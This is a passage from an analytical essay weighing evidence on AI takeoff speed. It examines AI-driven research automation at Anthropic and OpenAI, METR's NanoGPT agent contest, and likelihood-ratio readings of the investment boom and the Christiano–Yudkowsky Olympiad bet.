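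They compare this with what Anthropic's engineers have reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, published with the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it applies to people's work and not to research as a whole, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough.

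This conclusion is reasonable for the period as a whole, but it depends heavily on two uncertain numbers. One is how quickly algorithms have been improving, for which Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows their threshold recalculated for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
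|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% they infer from Anthropic's survey would already be enough at tenfold. Tadepalli finds the same weakness in his own model, where uncertainty about efficiency progress matters more than all the other inputs combined.

The timing of the productivity gain is also uncertain. If all of the fourfold improvement came in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent gain was about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If engineers also exaggerated, and the real improvement was only twofold, the recent gain was again 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has probably been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

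They also describe how money can strengthen the feedback. Better AI raises a company's revenue, the company buys more chips and data, and these produce better AI. In their fuller model, acceleration depends on the sum of the software feedback and this economic feedback, which must reach 1. With a gain of 9% a point, the software part comes to about 0.6, so the economic part would have to supply the other 0.4. Spending would then help cause the acceleration. But building data centres takes much longer than changing software, so an acceleration that relied on them would probably be slower and much easier for outsiders to see.

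One experiment suggests that AI agents run out of research ideas sooner than people do. METR based it on a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and The Decoder reports that each further 1% took them roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 of labour. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let them spend up to $10,000. The models found some improvements cheaply, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that can pick only the lower apples on a tree, so adding robots would clear the lower branches sooner but leave the rest. If AI labour works this way, laboratories don't yet have the abundant research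 labour that the whole argument depends on.

### What laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic has published the most detailed measure of how far it has automated its research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes this measure, an index that rates the company's work on a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI isn't involved, and at level 5 it works with no human in the loop. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none at level 5.

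The large rise in six months doesn't translate directly into faster research. If Claude did that 26% instantly and without supervision, the formula from the previous section gives a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Claude's help with other work would add an unknown amount. Anthropic also chose the records and used its own models to make the ratings.

Its figures for code have a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also published in 2026, presents evidence from the company's own staff, including an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each engineer merges per day, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The same engineers put their productivity gain at about four times, and technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. Human code review is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. AI's effect therefore appears smaller the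 more a measure counts finished research rather than its inputs.

OpenAI said in early September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

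A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows how much its median researcher spends on coding agents per day. The figure was close to zero in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is a serious research cost. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI clearly wants the work these agents do, but this spending is an input to research, and it could grow large without making the company's research much faster.

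In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concludes that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. This fits the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. Both rely on what companies choose to reveal. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that it may be hard to detect or rule out an extreme explosion in advance.

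### What each side should expect next

If compute is the bottleneck, progress should keep following chip purchases however much research AI takes over, and should slow if laboratories' compute stops growing. Anthropic's index could, for example, reach 60 or 70% while Epoch's Capabilities Index rose no faster than it does now. Proponents of a fast takeoff should expect Epoch's index to rise faster without a matching rise in compute, and to keep rising if spending falls. A slump in investment would therefore be an unusually good test, because it would help separate the effects of compute from those of using AI in research, which have grown together for years.

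The difference should appear earlier in how laboratories divide their research budgets. In the example at the start of this section, if labour has multiplied by 100 and each input earns what it contributes, experiments take up 99% of the budget when labour and experiments are complements and 9% when they are substitutes. So if labour can replace experiments, laboratories should move chips from experiments to running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which is the direction fast-takeoff proponents would expect. But those agents may mainly be replacing human programmers, and a share that grows 100-fold from almost nothing can still be small. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for research.

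Chip prices are a less useful test. Todd suggests that they may be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But chips would become more valuable both if research were limited by the compute available for experiments and if AI researchers could do an expert's work on a few chips, so rising prices would not distinguish between the two.

Further contests like METR's could also help. Someone who expects a fast takeoff should expect newer agents to keep finding improvements after $10,000 or $100,000 of work, while someone who thinks AI finds only the easier improvements should expect them to level off again at a similar cost relative to people. Contests that require agents to invent a new method should matter more than those that have them tune an existing one.

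The lack of acceleration so far is weaker evidence against a sharp jump than it may seem, because the feedback can pass its threshold before anyone sees progress speed up, as the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also implies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures together, including the share of the research budget spent on capital instead of people.

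To measure σ more directly, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could give its own research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, with AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra people. Doubling the labour would reveal little, since the two cases differ by only 13 percentage points in the example. Giving some teams 100 times as many agents and no extra chips for experiments would reveal much more. Anthropic already has about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its most-used internal platform, so it could run a trial of that size.

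## How far the boom should change one's view

Until a laboratory runs a trial like that, anyone weighing the two views has to work with less direct evidence, including the boom itself. The usual way to measure how much it counts is the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the boom if takeoff will be slow, divided by its probability if takeoff will be fast. Multiplying the odds a person held beforehand by the ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards:

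odds after = odds before × P(boom | slow) ÷ P(boom | fast)

If the investment boom was three times as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one, seeing it triples a person's odds on a slow takeoff. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 75%, and someone who starts at 20% ends at about 43%. If the boom was equally likely on both views, it changes nothing, however dramatic it is. Christiano's expectation of heavy investment therefore supports a slow takeoff only if the boom was less likely on the fast view, and people disagree about how much less likely it was.

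### Christiano's calculation

Christiano put numbers on this in his 2023 exchange with Byrnes. He measured AI's impact before takeoff by the yearly revenue of general AI systems. On the slow view, this revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars in the years before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view it falls short of that, but he didn't know by how much, so he spread the fast view's prediction from $10 million, which represents something like ten people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

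He spread it evenly on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold increase the same probability. There are six tenfold steps between $10 million and $10 trillion, so each gets one-sixth. Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up. If the fast view were right, there would have been a one-third chance of takeoff before revenue got that far, and a two-thirds chance of getting there first. On the slow view, AI was practically certain to get there. The ratio is therefore 1 divided by 2/3, or 3/2 in favour of a slow takeoff. At $100 billion, revenue has passed four of the six steps and the ratio is 3. For revenue of R dollars a year, it is

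6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ R)

In 2023 Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion in two or three years, or sooner. By late 2026 two companies alone had a combined run rate of more than ten times that.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* at the end of September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Adding the roughly $65 billion last reported for Anthropic gives $135 billion and a ratio of about 3.2. The OpenAI figure was probably too high, since EconoTimes gives about $50 billion for the same date. But Anthropic's figure has since risen, and the newer combined run rate of $131 billion still gives a ratio of 3.2.

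Spending gives a higher ratio, about 5.3 for the $725 billion that the four largest spenders planned for 2026. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of $20 billion or even $100 billion hardly changes the result. The ratio is still about 5.3 with the latest guidance in Fitzgerald or the total of close to $750 billion in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, counts five companies and gets as much as $828 billion, which gives 5.5. Even the $1,163 billion that LaC News24 reports as a possible total for 2027 gives only 6.4.

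It matters more whether capital expenditure belongs in the calculation at all. Christiano's argument for counting cost applies to companies that reinvest what their AI produces, but these four have relied mostly on older businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic's own costs, about $154 billion a year, are closer to what he had in mind and give a ratio of 3.3, so 3.2 is a fairer result than 5.3.

Spending and revenue measure the same boom, so multiplying the two factors would count it twice. For anyone who already applied the factor of 3/2 in 2023, the rise from $1 billion to $131 billion justifies a further factor of about 2.1, not the full 3.2.

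### Testing the assumptions

Byrnes told Christiano that the even spread wasn't his prediction and that Christiano shouldn't attribute it to him. Christiano replied that he was using other people's statements as a source of hypotheses to work out what was true, and that he would keep updating whether or not those people made formal predictions. That's reasonable, but the ratio then depends on a forecast that Christiano made up for his opponents. The table shows how the ratio changes if the fast view's range has different ends.

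| Range of AI impact on the fast view | Ratio at $131 billion of revenue | Ratio at $730 billion of spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| $100 billion to $10 trillion | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 |

Christiano offered the $100 trillion ceiling as a more generous version. The odds don't change in the last row because the fast view's whole range is above both figures.

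The bottom of the range is the weaker part of his calculation. Byrnes argued that everyone had long known there was at least $1 billion a year of work for AI that had nothing to do with a takeoff. If reaching $1 billion was practically guaranteed under both views, it is evidence for neither. He said the slow view included an obvious prediction, that the industry would exceed $1 billion, and a controversial one, that it would exceed $100 trillion, and that people should wait for evidence on the second. He admitted that he was guessing what had been obvious to people in the past without checking what they had said.

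He was probably right about $1 billion, which removes the original 3/2 entirely. It's harder to say the same of $131 billion. When Yudkowsky spoke to Christiano in 2021, he could imagine a hundred-billion-dollar industry in artificial companions, so at least one prominent defender had allowed for revenue on this scale. But he could imagine such an industry without thinking it practically certain. A lower limit between $1 billion and $100 billion seems fair, which puts the ratio between 1.1 and 2.1.

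The calculation also assumes that language models are the right kind of AI to count. Christiano thought most people in the AI safety community would agree that they were, but Byrnes doesn't, which was the point of his tritium analogy. If a reader thinks there is an even chance that Byrnes is right, and that $131 billion of revenue would in that case be equally likely on both views, the calculation changes. With Christiano's original range, the probability of the observation on the fast view rises from 0.31 to about 0.66, and the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.5.

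Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice. Christiano called revenue a reasonable indicator of how general AI had become and how much work it was automating. If AI kept getting more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical that a fundamental divide separated it from real intelligence. Byrnes replied that once people had changed their minds about what language models could do, it wasn't obvious what else they would learn from the revenue, which in 2023 was tiny compared with that of the information technology industry. He was mostly surprised that it was so low. Revenue measures usefulness in a way that a test score can't, but readers who have already taken the models' abilities into account should give it less weight.

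### Alice and Bob

Christiano complained in 2023 that defenders of fast takeoff weren't taking responsibility for their view's predictions. As far as he could tell, the view allowed practically anything to happen until right at the end. He argued that such a view must become less credible as time passes.

Alice thinks the world will end at time 1. Bob thinks it is equally likely to end at any moment between time 0 and time 1. If the world still exists at time t, Alice gave this a probability of 1 and Bob gave it a probability of 1 − t. The ratio in Alice's favour is 1 ÷ (1 − t), which is 3/2 when a third of the time has passed and 3 when two-thirds has. The earlier revenue calculation works the same way, with steps of revenue in place of time.

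Christiano himself raised the complaint that no similar evidence could ever support the fast view, and thought that was just how it is. The example is still fair to Bob. Suppose an observer starts at even odds. By time 2/3, there is a one-in-three chance that the world has ended and proved Bob right. In the other two-thirds of cases, Bob's probability falls to 25%. The average of those outcomes is still 50%. Because Bob would be proved right by a single sudden event, one should expect a long run of small losses before it even if he is right.

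Bob's prediction becomes steadily less credible only because he spread it evenly over the period. If he had predicted that the world would end in the last tenth of the period, its survival until then would not be evidence for or against his prediction. Byrnes's position is closer to this one, and so is that of anyone who expects takeoff to begin when AI automates research, however much money AI earns before then.

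Evidence for the fast view could also appear before takeoff. In a 2021 conversation (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky), Christiano named several events that would support Yudkowsky's view. One was AI that should be able to run a fully automated factory for building factories, but that companies either didn't use or got only mild economic effects from. Another was AI that could fully replace human programmers while total investment in improving it was still small. He would also be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on compute, and more surprised the later this happened.

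The boom has practically ruled out the event involving programmers, because investment is no longer small. This is real evidence for Christiano, who described it in advance. The other two events could still happen.

### The claim both sides may share

Some of what the boom shows is about whether deep learning will transform the world at all, which is a separate question from takeoff speed. In the same 2023 exchange, Christiano said that rapid growth in revenue and investment was practically necessary if deep learning was going to transform the world, and that 25% was a generous estimate of the chance of seeing such growth if it wasn't. By those estimates, the growth was at least four times as likely if deep learning was going to transform the world. He said he had moved from 25% to 50% on the chance that scaling up deep learning would lead to transformation soon. That change takes a likelihood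 ratio of 3, and a ratio of 4 would have taken him to 57%, so he moved slightly less than his own estimates implied.

A defender of fast takeoff can accept this whole update. Someone who expects the jump to come when language models automate AI research needs deep learning to be that powerful. Byrnes doesn't need it to be, because he expects language models to level off, so this part of the evidence is unwelcome to him. He replied in 2023 that an ordinary person would find it wild to hear that language models had already given direct evidence of transforming the world more than electricity, aeroplanes, computer chips and the internet combined. Christiano answered that a claim can sound wild and still have evidence behind it.

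Greater confidence in deep learning can even lower one's probability of a slow takeoff, because it means expecting AGI sooner, with less time for a four-year doubling of world output first. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives slow takeoff a 70% chance if AGI comes after 2035 and a 20% chance if it comes sooner. If the boom raises their probability of AGI before 2035 from 25% to 50%, their overall probability of a slow takeoff falls from about 58% to 45%. Christiano's calculation misses this effect because it depends on how high AI revenue gets before takeoff, but not on when that happens.

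### Four hypotheses instead of two

People who treat "fast takeoff" as a single hypothesis miss most of what they can learn from the boom, because its versions differ so much in what they imply about investment. The next table splits fast takeoff into three versions. It assumes that exactly one of the table's four hypotheses is true, and all its priors and probabilities of a boom are invented.

| Hypothesis | Before the boom | Probability of a boom | After the boom |
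|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 50% | 0.8 | 65% |
| Fast takeoff from a small team in a neglected field | 20% | 0.1 | 3% |
| Fast takeoff from a new method | 15% | 0.6 | 15% |
| Fast takeoff from automated AI research | 15% | 0.7 | 17% |

Each figure in the last column is the prior multiplied by the probability next to it, then divided by the sum of all four products. The products are 0.40, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.105, which add up to 0.615.

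Slow takeoff gains 15 points, nearly all from the hypothesis of a small team in a neglected field. The new-method hypothesis stays where it was. Automated research gains a little, even though it's a version of fast takeoff, because the boom was more likely under it than on average across the four hypotheses. The boom had a probability of 0.43 under the three fast hypotheses combined, so it was about 1.9 times as likely under slow takeoff.

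The result depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who never took the neglected field seriously might have split the fast view's 50% equally between the new method and automated research. With the same probabilities of a boom, they would move to only 55% for slow takeoff.

The size of the update also depends on how one describes the boom. The probability of 0.8 under the slow view is for heavy spending. Christiano had expected revenues in the trillions to go with that spending, and they haven't appeared. If a boom like the actual one has a probability of only 0.5 under the slow view, and the other three numbers stay the same, the probability of slow takeoff ends at 54%. A critic could reply that it's too early to expect trillions, which may be right, but then it's also too early to count the spending fully in favor of the slow view.

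With numbers like these, a ratio of about 2 is easier to defend than 3, and 5 looks much too high. A reader who starts at 50% would move to 67% with a ratio of 2.

### The cost of revising a view afterwards

After seeing the table, a defender of fast takeoff may give up the small-team hypothesis and say that automated research was always the important case. But if they still give fast takeoff 50%, they have moved the small team's 20% to the remaining fast hypotheses without any evidence. In the table, those hypotheses rise only from 30% to 32%. Changing a theory often improves it, but the new version should start with the probability its defender would have given it before knowing what happened.

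The same rule applies to defenders of slow takeoff. If they now say that spending without trillions in revenue is just what they had in mind, the boom should count for less as evidence for their view.

It is hard to judge in hindsight which view predicted events better. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he and Christiano each felt his own view easily allowed for the present-day world, and presumably each thought the other's view would have done worse at predicting it (Christiano and colleagues). He imagined them trying to bet on a trend in AI performance, with each claiming the trend for his own view.

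He did try to commit himself in advance, saying that once investment in a single model passed $50 billion, the world would start to feel at least a little more like Christiano's. Such spending was compatible with his own view, but he thought Christiano's predicted it more narrowly. Training a model for $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's total costs were running at about $84 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, so spending $50 billion on one model is no longer far-fetched, though it probably hasn't happened yet.

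The $10 trillion test is less useful than it sounds. When Yudkowsky repeated it in 2022, Christiano answered that he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on one model until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. He expected to give much higher odds than Yudkowsky on $1 billion training runs. Such a run wouldn't disprove Yudkowsky's worldview, but Christiano thought worldviews are usually "modestly undermined" and seldom falsified.

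Neither man gave a probability for the boom in these conversations. Any probability given now, including the 0.8 and the 0.1 in the table, comes from someone who already knows that the boom happened.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did write down probabilities for one event. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms, which required that developers build the AI before the contest it was tested on and that it work within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave gold an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He wouldn't have been surprised by a bronze or silver medal.

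Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money, and agreed in advance how much each could gain. A gold medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's figure as on Christiano's, so it would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit (a likelihood ratio of 2). If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want to claim more than a factor of two if he won, and asked him to state a higher probability beforehand in that case. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have stood to gain two bits or lose a little under half a bit.

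In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results good enough for gold at the International Math Olympiad, which only about 10% of human competitors won that year (Davies (2025)). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organisers certified Google's result, while OpenAI, which hadn't entered, published its own. A public prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. It resolved to yes that December, and a commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

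Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. The result shows that Christiano was too confident about this one question. Christiano had admitted beforehand that neither of them had thought about it very carefully. One commenter would have put the chance of a gold medal at 30%.

Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that sociological facts and engineering effort limit progress more than a slow, smooth increase in scale does. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.3 in favour of hard takeoff. If this evidence is independent of his revenue calculation, which gave a ratio of 3.2 in favour of slow takeoff, the two together would favour slow takeoff by a ratio of only about 1.4.

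The actual medals deserve less weight than that. Christiano had said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems. Both systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and failed to solve the hardest one. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved.

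Christiano also warned in 2022 that the bet had little bearing on whether heavy investment would come before takeoff, or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. People had invested little in theorem proving, and it had little economic impact, so a surprise there is consistent with his view that jumps happen mostly where few people are working.
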